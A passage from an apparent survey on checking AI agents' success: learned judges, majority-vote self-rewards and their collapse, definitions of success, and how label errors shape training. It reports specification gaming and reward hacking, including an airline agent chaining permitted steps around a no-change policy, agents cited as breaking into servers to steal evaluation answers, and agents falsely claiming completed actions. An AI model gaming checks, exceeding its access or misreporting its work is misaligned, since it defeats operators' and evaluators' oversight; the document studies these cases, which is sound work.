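Tools added about 13 points for both models that had them. GPT-5 mini gained most on presentations, where its score rose from 45.1 to 76.3, and least on one group of database tasks, where it rose from 65.5 to 67.3. But Gemini 3 Pro without tools beat GPT-5 mini with them, so access to the environment doesn't always make up for a weaker model. Giving DeepSeek-V3.2 more turns to interact with the environment improved its scores. More reasoning didn't always raise scores, since GPT-5 mini scored 76.0 at medium effort but 73.8 at high effort.

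The judge still has to choose what to inspect. If an agent had to add notes to every slide in a presentation, one slide without notes proves that it failed. *VERICUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 instead asked for a comparison of every slide and never reached a verdict. Their system, VeriCUA, trains a small model to choose better checks.

VeriCUA has two parts, a Judge and a Probe. The Judge lists the conditions for success and marks each one satisfied, violated or unresolved. The attempt fails if any condition is violated and succeeds if all are satisfied. Otherwise the Judge sends the unresolved conditions to the Probe, a separate model that operates the application and reports what it finds. The Judge can use the Probe at most twice. An attempt that is still unresolved gets a reward of 0, the same as a failed one.

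Wang and colleagues first trained the Judge to imitate a larger model's verification records, using only those that reached the correct verdict. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, giving the highest reward for a correct verdict without the Probe and a larger penalty for a wrong verdict if the Judge had not used the Probe. This encouraged the Judge to stop when the recording was enough and to investigate when it wasn't. Each final state allowed only one attempt at verification, because probing can change the state and rerunning the agent may not reproduce it. The training method therefore compared rewards across different final states.

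The table shows how often each judge agreed with the benchmarks' checking scripts. VeriCUA trained only on desktop tasks from OSWorld.

| Judge | OSWorld (desktop) | MobileWorld (phone) | WebArena-Verified (web) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 81.9% | 64.0% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, prompted | 73.7% | 73.5% | 61.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, trained as VeriCUA | 82.0% | 77.5% | 62.8% |

Training brought the small model level with GPT-5.4 on desktop tasks, and its advantage was larger on phones. The Probe accounted for much of VeriCUA's accuracy. Without it, the trained Judge agreed with the OSWorld scripts only 74.1% of the time. In one case, the Judge had to determine whether the agent had disabled a presentation setting that no screenshot showed. The Judge's instructions specified which menu to open, and the Probe found the setting in two steps. A check that named the setting but not its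 location took nine steps and produced no answer.

Wang and colleagues also used the verdicts to train an agent. Before training, the agent solved 123 of 280 tasks at least once in four tries. It solved 128 after training with the untrained judge's rewards and 132 after training with VeriCUA's. On 74 tasks that used several applications and were not in the training set, the count rose from 13 to 15 with the untrained judge and to 17 with VeriCUA. The results favour VeriCUA, but only by a few tasks.

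A Probe could open the calendar meeting after the assistant finished and check whether the new date was still there. This would separate the 20 saved form entries from the 10 unsaved ones, even if the assistant ended every attempt with the same confident message.

VeriCUA's training labels could still teach it to reject some valid solutions. The labels come from OSWorld's checking scripts, so training rewards the Judge for agreeing with a script even when the script wrongly rejects an attempt, as some scripts did in Cui and colleagues' review. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi and colleagues also started from scripts for their desktop tasks, but they corrected the labels by inspecting every attempt by hand. This takes more work, but a correct solution that the script's author overlooked can then count as a success.

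## Rewarding answers on which the model agrees with itself

A developer who has no reference solution and no judge can have a model attempt the same problem many times and reward the most common answer. This uses no demonstrations, so an unusual line of reasoning gets full reward if it reaches that answer, but any other answer gets none, even if it is correct.

### Voting on the answer

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, call their version test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the test questions themselves, without their answers. Each round has these steps:

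1. The model writes 64 solutions to a question.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each solution.
3. The most common answer becomes a stand-in for the correct label.
4. The program passes 32 of the solutions to training, with a reward of 1 for each one that matches the label and 0 for the rest.
5. Reinforcement learning updates the model, and the updated model votes in the next round.

The table shows the average percentage of single attempts that were correct, before and after training, for four of the models. AIME 2024 and AMC are sets of competition problems, MATH-500 has 500 mathematics problems of varying difficulty, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions.

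| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the largest gain there amounts to about eight problems. The gains on GPQA were small, possibly because its questions are multiple-choice. With few options, wrong answers are more likely to coincide and win the vote.

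### When the most common answer is wrong

Suppose the right answer to a question is 15, and a model's ten solutions give 12 five times, 15 three times, and 9 and 20 once each. The vote makes 12 the label. GRPO, the algorithm that Zuo and colleagues used, then compares each reward with the others in its group. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in automatic rewards, give the formula as

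A = (r − mean) / standard deviation,

leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes solutions with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely.

| Answer | Solutions | Reward from the vote | A from the vote | True reward | A from true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (wrong) | 5 | 1 | +1 | 0 | −0.65 |
| 15 (right) | 3 | 0 | −1 | 1 | +1.53 |
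| 9 and 20 (wrong) | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.65 |

The vote pushes the model towards 12, and pushes it away from 15 as hard as from 9 or 20. Repeating the process makes the error worse. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, calculate how far one round could go. If p is the majority answer's share and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current model, the best policy under the vote's reward raises that share to

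p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

With β = 1, the share of solutions that give 12 would rise from 50% to 73% and then to 88%, while the share that give 15 would fall from 30% to 16% and then to 7%. Real updates move the shares only part of this distance each time, but He and colleagues prove that if the same answer keeps winning and its share keeps growing, that share approaches 100%.

The same process helps when the most common answer is right. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses questions with two possible answers. If each solution is right 60% of the time, a vote among 11 solutions is right about 75% of the time, and a vote among 101 about 98%. If each solution is right 40% of the time, those figures fall to 25% and 2%. A larger sample therefore makes the vote more consistent but can't correct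 a wrong majority. The paper's training method is more cautious when votes are split, and it matched or beat the best rival in 24 of 30 comparisons. It can't detect a wrong answer that wins by a wide margin, because such a vote looks reliable.

With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with far fewer than half the votes if the wrong votes are spread over many answers. How often it wins depends on how hard the questions are. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the majority answer was wrong on 26% of MATH-500 questions and 73% of AIME 2024 questions.

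Zuo and colleagues attribute the gains on AIME 2024 partly to what they call a "lucky hit", in which the voted label is wrong but a wrong answer still correctly gets a reward of 0 because it doesn't match the label. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training, only 37% of the voted labels were right, but 92% of the individual rewards were, because the model's wrong answers rarely matched each other.

The 92% is only about five points better than giving 0 to every solution, which would have been right about 87% of the time because the model solved only about 13% of these problems per attempt. Whenever the voted label is wrong, every reward of 1 goes to a wrong solution. GRPO also gives each rewarded solution a larger advantage when fewer solutions share the winning answer. If a wrong answer wins with two votes out of ten, A is +2 for each of those solutions, compared with +1 when it wins with five.

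### Rewards from the model's confidence

Voting requires answers that a program can compare. A confidence reward instead scores each solution from the probabilities that the model gave to the words it wrote, or to the alternatives at each step. One version multiplies the probabilities of all the words in the solution. Another averages their logarithms:

r = (1/T) Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where x is the question and T is the number of words (strictly, tokens, which can be parts of words). A third, called self-certainty, measures how far the model's predictions for each next word are from treating every word as equally likely. All of these assume that the model is more confident when it is right.

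He et al. trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with five such rewards, including voting, and found that they failed in different ways. Multiplying the probabilities of the words in a solution favours short solutions. If every word has a probability of 0.9, ten words score 0.35 and a hundred score 0.00003. The model trained with this reward learned to answer too briefly. Averaging the probabilities removes this bias but rewards padding, because repeated text is easy to predict. Voting and self-certainty deteriorated most slowly.

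### Collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used voting to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on much larger sets of questions, and tested it on competition problems outside those sets. Its scores at first rose about as fast as with true labels, and peaked at roughly double their starting level. When the model trained on DAPO, a set of 17,398 difficult problems, its scores peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, just as the reward from voting jumped. The model had started to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every question, which earned the maximum reward because identical answers always agree.

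He and colleagues varied the settings of all five rewards, and nearly every run eventually deteriorated. Their most stable setup lasted about 1,000 steps. Runs that voted over more solutions per question collapsed sooner, within 180 steps for 32 solutions and within 220 for 16. Runs with eight or fewer remained stable for a full pass through the data.

Collapse is less likely when the set of training questions is small. In tests by He et al., training on 32 or 128 problems did not cause a collapse, but training on 512 or more did. Shafayat et al. suggest that with few questions, the model soon settles on one answer to each, so all its solutions to a question get the same reward and training stops changing the model. After they trained on the 30 AIME problems, the model gave a single answer to nearly every question. Stable test-time training is therefore not evidence that the labels are right.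 When He et al. trained a model on 32 problems for which the majority answer was almost always wrong, its scores on other problems still improved.

Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to prevent or delay the collapse:

- They set aside 1% of the problems with true labels to show when to stop training.
- They took all the votes from the original model, so that the labels could not change as the trained model did.
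- They trained only on the easiest third of the problems, which a developer can pick out without labels by choosing those with the largest majorities.

*Co-rewarding* (2025) attributes the collapse to the model producing its own reward from a single view of each question. It either adds a second view of the question or takes the reward from a source separate from the model being trained.

A little outside evidence can show whether a stable majority is right, which none of these remedies can do. Gupta and Joshi describe a system that checks the majority answer with Lean, a program for verifying mathematical proofs. It averaged 35.40 on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 with true labels. In another study, true labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse only when the researchers chose those problems deliberately rather than at random. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement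 Learning* (2026) uses a software tool to check answers, so that a common wrong answer can lose the vote.

### New ability or better use of old ability

Models trained with TTRL score higher than a majority vote among the original model's answers, which they could not do if they only learned to repeat those majority answers. He and colleagues report that a vote among 1,024 solutions from the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.8%, while single attempts after training scored 68.1%. Their table attributes these results to AIME 2024, but the scores after training match Zuo and colleagues' results on AMC. He and colleagues conclude that TTRL "genuinely enhances" the model's ability.

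Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B may largely have learned to finish its solutions and present the answer properly, which could explain part of the gain. When Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 by difficulty, the untrained model scored 25.9% on the easiest problems and 32.5% on the second-hardest group, so difficulty can't have been its main obstacle. Training raised the score on the easiest problems to 71.2% and cut the average solution from 2,339 tokens to 624, with a limit of 3,072. The problems may also have been in some models' training data. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B.

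Results for individual problems also suggest that training mostly reinforces what the model already tends to do. He and colleagues trained a model on each of 25 problems separately, using a confidence reward. Its preferred answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, whether it was right did not change. But training on some problems can also change the answers to others. Training on six other problems, on which the most confident solution was usually wrong, corrected the model's answers to the two problems that had gone from wrong to right. This may be how training can beat the original vote without teaching the model much that is new.

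In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems across three models. They classed 44.5% as solvable throughout, 0.7% as newly learned and 21.6% as degraded. For Llama 3.2 3B on MATH-500, 53.8% were degraded and 0.2% learned, yet the model's overall score rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. If the model had failed every degraded problem, it could have scored at most 46.2%, so "degraded" must include problems it still sometimes solved.

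On problems that this model ended up getting wrong, the right answer won about 58% of votes early in training but almost none in the final third. Lin and colleagues therefore give a small reward to any losing answer with at least about a quarter of the votes, as long as the winner keeps changing. In the example above, 15 would get this reward, but so would a wrong answer with three votes. Together with two other safeguards, the reward raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 42.3% with ordinary TTRL to 45.5%.

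Another option is a bonus for rare answers. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) calculates how large the bonus must be to prevent collapse. For policies with one leading answer and groups of G solutions, its weight must exceed 1/log(G − 1), or about 0.37 for groups of 16, if the algorithm adds the bonus before dividing by the standard deviation. If the algorithm adds it afterwards, the weight must be two to three times larger. On MATH-500, the bonus made the model more likely to find the right answer at least once in 32 attempts, but less likely to find it in a single attempt. Hwang and Hwang also prove that exploration that treats all answers alike preserves their order of popularity, so it can keep a less popular correct answer among the solutions but can't make it the most popular.

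### Why voting is hard to apply to agents

Correct solutions to a mathematics problem usually end in the same number, but correct attempts at an agent's task may have no text in common. *EnvFactory* (2026), which trains agents to use software tools, notes that an agent can often look up independent facts in any order and vary some settings without affecting the outcome. It scores attempts against a reference sequence of tool calls and a reference final database. According to *GUICrafter* (2026), agents that improve by practising on graphical interfaces typically depend on written tasks and on carefully built reward models, simulated environments or rubrics. Zuo and colleagues leave agents to future work.

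If the calendar developer compared whole trajectories, every attempt might differ in some click or pointer movement, so no answer would win. Comparing the assistant's closing messages would produce a winner, perhaps "I've moved the meeting", but the ten attempts that left the form unsaved could also end with that message. Some methods group answers by meaning instead of exact wording, but here that would only group together more messages claiming that the meeting was moved.

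A vote on the calendar's final state is more promising. If the program reads only the meeting dates, the 20 correct drags (route A) and 20 saved form entries (route B) all end in the same state. That state gets 40 votes and wins unless more than 40 failures all end in another state. If it wins, the form entries get full reward even though nobody demonstrated them.

The choice of what to compare can reverse this result. Suppose 30 of the failures leave the calendar unchanged, ten because the assistant never saved the form and 20 because the entry snapped back after the assistant dragged it. If the program compares the complete records, the successes split into two groups of 20 because the form adds an empty "location" field. The unchanged calendar then wins with 30 votes, and training teaches the assistant to leave the meeting where it was. Failures with different causes often leave everything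 unchanged, so they are less scattered than wrong answers in mathematics.

Single actions are easier to compare. Hwang and Hwang extend their analysis to robot models that choose each movement from a fixed set of ordered values. But voting on actions favours the most common one. In the earlier case of unreliable drags, 70 of the 100 calendar attempts began with a drag, so a vote on the first action would reward dragging even though attempts that began with the form were more likely to succeed.

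The model can also judge its own attempts. A study by He and colleagues tested this on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Solutions are hard to find but can be checked with simple arithmetic. The model attempted puzzles, gave a yes-or-no verdict on each answer and trained on those verdicts. An instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. Checking whether an office assistant saved a form is harder if the evidence isn't on the screen. A vote among several judges may not help much, because judges can make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges made such similar errors that their verdicts were worth about two independent votes.

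## Deciding whether an unforeseen solution counts

We have to define success before we can say that a vote, a judge or a test has mislabelled an attempt. In the calendar task, labelling a saved form entry (route B) 0 is correct if success means dragging the meeting to Thursday, but a false negative if success means getting it to Thursday by any route. The choice of definition depends on what the person who set the task wanted, so more recordings can't settle it.

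### Four definitions of success

A definition of success can require that an attempt follow a demonstrated route, reach a stated end state, reach that state within limits on the path, or do what a reasonable user meant. Suppose that in five of the 20 saved form entries, the assistant also deletes one of the meeting's invitees. The table shows whether these attempts succeed under each definition, and the resulting success rate for all 100 attempts.

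| Definition | Correct drag | Saved form entry | Saved form entry that deletes an invitee | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant drags the meeting to Thursday | Pass | Fail | Fail | 20% |
| The meeting ends up on Thursday | Pass | Pass | Pass | 40% |
| The meeting ends up on Thursday, and the assistant never alters the guest list or another appointment | Pass | Pass | Fail | 35% |
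| A reasonable user would say the assistant had done the job | Pass | Pass | Almost certainly fail | About 35% |

If success requires a drag, the attempts that delete an invitee fail, but only because they used the form. A drag that deleted an invitee would pass, as it would under the earlier test for the drag function.

A developer could add the correct guest list to the required end state, which would catch the deletion without limiting the path. But suppose the assistant deletes an invitee, notices the mistake and adds her back. She may have received a cancellation and made other plans, even though the final calendar is correct. A rule about the path can exclude this attempt, which would pass a check of the final calendar.

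Asking what a reasonable user meant catches problems that nobody listed. An assistant that moves the meeting to 3 a.m. on Thursday satisfies the second and third definitions, but few users would accept the result. However, graders have to guess what the user would accept, and they may disagree about a meeting at 7 p.m.

### What a reasonable user would accept

Microsoft's Universal Verifier, the judge that scores a rubric against screenshots, bases its verdict on the outcome on the question "would a reasonable user consider the task done?", as *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* puts it. The paper acknowledges that users differ. Someone who asks where NeurIPS 2025 takes place may or may not mind an answer that leaves out its second venue, in Mexico City.

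To make the verdicts more consistent, the researchers assume that the user's primary intent matters most. They expect a user to forgive an agent that rounds $5.95 to $6, but not one that buys an unrequested warranty along with the product, because the user is left with a purchase they didn't want. By the same reasoning, saving a form entry passes and deleting an invitee fails.

Switching to a different website is harder to judge. Suppose a user asks for a restaurant table through the booking site Resy, and the agent books one through OpenTable. The researchers assume that someone who wants a table is flexible about the platform "unless otherwise stated", but a user who names Resy has arguably stated a preference. Their list of agent errors includes never trying the specified platform and silently switching to another. Yet under their guidelines, an agent passes if it meets an obstacle, finds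 another source and delivers the correct result.

These rules are compatible if the agent tries Resy, cannot book there, and tells the user that it used OpenTable. They are less clear about an agent that goes straight to OpenTable. The user has a table, so the outcome may count as a success despite the agent's error, though a user who was collecting points on Resy might disagree.

The verdict can also depend on what the user has authorised or left unsaid, so checking the end state alone isn't always enough. An agent that stops at the checkout with the right product in the cart passes if it had no permission to buy and fails if it did. An agent also passes if it asks for essential information missing from the instruction, even though it hasn't yet done the task.

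### When annotators disagree

A Microsoft expert rejected eight of 30 attempts that AgentRewardBench's annotators had accepted. The sample was random, and every attempt in it had ended within the step limit.

The paper calls this a false positive rate of about 27%, but it is the share of accepted attempts that the expert rejected. With a sample of only 30, the share among all such attempts could plausibly be from 12% to 46%. AgentRewardBench has 312 such attempts, and if the expert rejected the same share of them as in the sample, the benchmark's overall success rate would fall from 27% to about 21%. The sample contained only accepted attempts, so it could reveal labels that were too generous but not ones that were too strict.

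Some of the eight disagreements may be oversights, like mistaking the phone screenshot for a desktop one. Others may come from different views of what the task required, and the published count doesn't separate the two.

An annotator's comments on another set of attempts show the difference. One agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The annotator at first trusted the agent's careful use of the search filters, but a second look was enough to establish that it had chosen the wrong car, because a cheaper one was visible in the results.

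Another agent listed the services available at several UPS pickup points. The annotator first gave it credit because these sounded like normal UPS services, then realised that none of the screenshots showed them. If the list was correct, the annotator would still have to decide whether a correct answer counts without evidence, and rechecking the screenshots would not settle that.

Working independently, the annotators disagreed about the outcome of 22 of the 106 attempts in this set. After reading the Universal Verifier's reasoning, they still disagreed about 18. Ground truth for such tasks therefore records how particular people applied particular guidelines. When a verifier and the annotators define success differently, some of the verifier's apparent errors will be cases where both applied their own definition correctly.

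### An airline ticket and a loophole

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had failed a benchmark task because it found a solution the benchmark's designers had not anticipated. The model was acting as an airline's customer-service agent in tau2-bench, which Advani used to study false claims of success. A distressed customer with a basic economy ticket wanted to fly two days later. The airline's policy did not allow changes to basic economy flights, so the benchmark required the agent to refuse.

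Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* reproduces the model's reasoning for a different answer. The policy also stated that "all reservations, including basic economy, can change cabin without changing the flights". The model planned to upgrade the customer's cabin, at extra cost, and then change the flights, which the policy allowed for higher cabins. The benchmark scored this as a failure.

Anthropic describes two more ways around the ban in the model's system card, a longer technical report. Sometimes the agent could move the customer back to a cheaper cabin after changing the flights. In other attempts, it cancelled the booking and made a new one, reasoning that this was not a "modification".

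The case for crediting the upgrade is that the policy allowed each step and the customer got the flights they wanted. The agent didn't falsify anything or hide the extra cost. A human employee who found the same option might earn praise for knowing the rules well. Anthropic's launch post calls the solution "insightful (and legitimate)".

The case against counting the upgrade as a success is that the agent was working for the airline as well as the customer. The system card describes the upgrade as a way to reach an outcome the policy was meant to prevent, and notes a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions. An employer who forbids a change may not want staff to look for a series of permitted steps with the same effect.

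Whether these solutions count depends largely on why the airline restricts basic economy tickets. If it wants to charge more for flexibility, a customer who upgrades has paid for it, but moving them back to basic economy afterwards would defeat that aim if the airline refunded the difference. If the airline wants to prevent every change to a basic economy trip, even the plain upgrade is a failure. Failing the plain upgrade is hard to justify on the wording that Anthropic quotes, because the policy expressly allows a change of cabin and sets no limit on what may follow. The case for counting the other two methods as successes is weaker.

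Anthropic also tested a policy that explicitly ruled out any path to a modification, and the model stopped using the loopholes. This suggests that the model would follow the restriction once the policy stated it clearly, but it doesn't show what the people who wrote the original policy would have wanted.

Anthropic submitted a corrected version of the airline tasks to the benchmark's owners. The table shows how the corrections changed three models' scores.

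| Airline tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.1% | 70.0% | 63.0% |
| Corrected | 87.8% | 77.4% | 77.9% |

Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were level on the original tasks but ten points apart on the corrected ones. The loopholes cannot account for all of this change, because Anthropic also corrected other faults in the tasks and grading. A footnote in the system card also gives Opus 4.5's original score as 67.9%. Anthropic advises against using the original airline section to compare models or to measure how well they follow policy.

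Such faults were common in the benchmark's predecessor, the original τ-bench. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page reports known problems with the grading or instructions in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Sierra, which created the benchmark, included several fixes from Anthropic in a later version, *𝜏³-Bench*. In its announcement, Sierra did not say whether the cabin upgrade should count.

### When the literal goal defeats the purpose

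Some unforeseen solutions are specification gaming, in which an agent meets the literal goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one example from a well-known collection that DeepMind researchers published in 2020, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red block's underside. The arm earned the reward by turning the red block upside down and leaving it on the table.

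More capable agents have more ways to do this. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident that OpenAI disclosed in 2026, in which agents broke into another organisation's servers to get the answers to an evaluation. The answers were correct, but the evaluation was meant to test whether the agents could work them out.

An automatic check may not distinguish specification gaming from an undemonstrated success, since both may reach the stated goal by an unfamiliar route. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the person who set the goal would still accept the result after learning how the agent reached it. For example, an office worker would have no reason to object to the assistant using the form, but someone running an evaluation would object to stolen answers.

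The airline case is harder because the customer would accept the upgrade, but the airline might not. Anthropic acknowledges that in other contexts, finding a clever way around an intended constraint could count as reward hacking, another name for this kind of gaming.

### How much freedom to allow

An open definition makes sense when the person who set the task cares about the result but not the method. Requiring the demonstrated route would also prevent the developer from recognising a better one, such as the form in the earlier case where dragging was unreliable.

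A stricter definition of success can preserve safeguards that the final result doesn't show. Suppose a shop requires its agents to check that a customer is eligible before issuing a refund. An agent that skips the check may still refund the right amount to an eligible customer. The omission does no harm this time, but the same agent would also refund an ineligible customer, and the result of one attempt can't reveal that.

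Restrictions can also protect people whose wishes the user might ignore. For example, a user may be happy that the assistant freed a room for Thursday by cancelling someone else's booking. A definition based only on the user's satisfaction would count this as a success, unless it assumes that a reasonable user also cares about the other person.

The choice between letting the agent find its own route and requiring a familiar one depends largely on whether the developer can list what must not happen. For a calendar task, a short list may be enough: the agent must not remove invitees, change other appointments or share private details. The developer can then accept any route that follows these rules. If the possible harms are hard to foresee or impossible to undo, it is safer to require a familiar route and have a person review any attempt that departs from it.

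Anthropic advises businesses to name the outcome they want to prevent, because a rule against one method leaves other methods open. For example, the rule "Every invitee must stay invited throughout" protects the guest list whether the assistant drags the meeting or uses the form.

### Scoring the path as well as the result

OSWorld-Pro divides 305 desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals that the agent must complete in order, and it scores each subgoal instead of checking only the final files. Wang and colleagues count a task as complete if the agent achieves every subgoal that human annotators considered feasible. An agent that fails at the ninth subgoal gets credit for the first eight, while a check of the final result would give it the same 0 as an agent that failed at the start.

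Agents can rank differently on the two measures. GPT-5.6 Sol completed more of the feasible subgoals than Claude Opus 5 (93.1% compared with 85.6%) but slightly fewer whole tasks (74.8% compared with 75.7%). Claude Opus 4.8 completed the most whole tasks (77.7%).

GPT-5.6 Sol also served as the judge. Its verdict on whether an agent had completed a subgoal matched the human label 94.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for a second human. It was much worse at recognising impossible subgoals, so the final scores use human decisions about feasibility.

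Subgoals allow more freedom than a recorded list of clicks, but they can still favour one route. A language model divided each task into subgoals and assigned an application to each, and annotators corrected the results. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that computer tasks often allow several approaches. If a calendar task had "open the month view" as a subgoal, an assistant that used the form instead could not get full marks.

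An agent can complete every subgoal and still behave badly. The annotators recorded which subgoal each step was aimed at, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. They had no label for forbidden actions, so an assistant could delete an invitee and still complete every subgoal. In one run, Opus 5 took 59 steps unrelated to its goal and still completed all its subgoals.

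*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tests more directly whether judges notice when an agent breaks procedure. In its simulated support desk, agents must check eligibility before issuing a refund, although the refund tool works without the check. Mohammadi scripted 100 correct runs and created 300 faulty ones, each by changing a single step in a correct run. In some faulty runs, the agent skips the eligibility check but refunds the right amount and sends the same reply as in the correct run.

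A judge that reads only the customer's request and the final reply has no way to detect such a fault. It may still appear to, if it flags many runs for other reasons. Mohammadi therefore measures

Δ = (share of faulty runs flagged) − (share of their correct originals flagged).

Four types of fault left the reply unchanged. When a 14-billion-parameter model read only the request and reply, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with these faults, and it flagged the correct originals just as often. When it read every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faulty runs and none of the 100 correct ones.

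The instructions also made a difference. In a later test, the same model read every step but was told to judge only whether the reply was sound, and Δ fell from 1 to 0.69.

The step-by-step judge often missed invented statements in the agent's reply. In another group of faulty runs, the agent followed the procedure and then added one of four such statements to its message. The judge always caught one of these statements, but it caught the other three only once in 42 runs. In one of them, the agent told the customer that it had cancelled a subscription, although nothing else in the run mentioned one.

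The step-by-step judge was also less reliable on runs by a real agent. Of 60 such runs, 13 broke a rule or ended with the wrong outcome. All 13 had stopped too early, often with a reply that sounded like a resolution. The step-by-step judge flagged six of these 13 runs and four of the other 47. A judge that read only the reply flagged 11 of the 13, but also 18 of the other 47.

Mohammadi also tried a simple rule that required certain tools in a fixed sequence. On the scripted runs, it caught all 50 cases in which the agent looked up the order again instead of reading the policy, with no false alarms. On the real agent's runs, the same rule rejected 27 of the 47 that had passed the other automatic checks. Some of those 27 may have skipped a step that mattered, since the other checks did not test for this. But every correct script followed the same route, so the lack of false alarms on the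 scripted runs was no evidence that the rule would accept other valid routes.

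## What wrong labels do to training and to reported success rates

A label is wrong if it contradicts the developer's definition of success. Two verifiers that each reject half of an assistant's successes can affect training very differently. One may only slow it down, while the other leads the assistant to abandon a method that works.

### How training removes a rejected route

The difference is easiest to see in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Zuo and colleagues used for voting. An attempt's advantage, A, is how many standard deviations its reward is above its group's average. Training makes attempts with a negative A less likely.

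This example uses ten calendar attempts in the usual proportions and counts an attempt as a success if it moves the meeting to Thursday by any route. The last column gives averages for a large group of attempts in the same proportions.

| Attempts | Number | Correct labels | Verifier accepts only drags | Verifier misses half of all successes at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct drags (A) | 2 | +1.22 | +2 | +0.75 |
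| Saved form entries (B) | 2 | +1.22 | −0.5 | +0.75 |
| Failures | 6 | −0.82 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The drag-only verifier gives a saved form entry the same advantage as a failure, so training discourages both equally. With a verifier that rejects successes at random, dragging and form entry both keep a positive advantage. Both verifiers have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so a developer could not tell them apart from those figures.

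The loss is also hard to reverse. GRPO can reinforce only actions the policy samples, so repairing the verifier won't restore route B if the assistant has stopped using the form.

### How random errors shrink the signal

Let ρ⁺ be the share of failures that a verifier accepts, and ρ⁻ the share of successes that it rejects. If errors depend only on whether the attempt succeeded, a success earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a failure earns ρ⁺. The difference is

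J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻,

a measure known as Youden's index, which is unrelated to the expected reward J(θ). A perfect verifier has a J of 1. A verifier that accepts successes and failures equally often has a J of 0.

Subtracting the group's mean removes any reward that successes and failures have in common, which leaves a signal of size J. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation σ, so the average advantage of a success exceeds that of a failure by

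J / σ, with σ = √(q(1 − q)),

where q is the share of attempts that the verifier accepts. In the calendar example, this gap is 2.04 with correct labels and 1.25 when the verifier misses half of the successes at random. J has halved, but the gap has shrunk by only about 39%, because rarer rewards also have a smaller standard deviation.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses the effect of this over a long training run. If J is positive, the share of failures shrinks towards zero. If J is 0, training doesn't push that share either way, and if J is negative, failures come to dominate. When J is positive, random errors would therefore change how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up.

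A single J can hide differences between routes. The drag-only verifier has a J of 0.5 overall, but 1 for drags and 0 for form entries. If it also accepted a few failed drags, J for form entries would be negative, so a saved form entry would receive less reward than the average failure.

The theory also predicts that a route can disappear even when every label is correct, so a vanished route isn't proof that the verifier was rejecting it. A common route appears more often in each group, so it gets more of the reinforcement. In Rad and colleagues' equations, a correct route gains on the others if its share of the successes exceeds the sum of the squares of all the routes' shares. If 60% of successes are drags and 40% are form entries, that sum is 0.52, so drags gain until they are the only route left. This result treats each route as a single action and leaves out the penalty that many trainers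 add to keep a policy close to its starting point.

### Experiments with random errors

Rad and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 10,239 Python problems and flipped the test verdicts at random. The table shows how many of 594 validation problems the model solved on the first attempt after 1,410 training steps. Before training, it solved about 12.8% of them.

| J | ρ⁺ | ρ⁻ | Solved |
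|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |

Training improved the model when J was positive and made it worse when J was negative. The evidence that noisy training eventually catches up is weaker, because every noisy run was still behind when training stopped.

At the same J, false positives did more damage than false negatives. The paper relates this to the speed of learning late in training, but its formulas predict faster late progress when there are no false negatives. The size of σ explains the difference better. Early in training, most attempts fail, so a verifier whose only errors are false negatives accepts very few of them. σ is therefore small, which gives each reward more influence.

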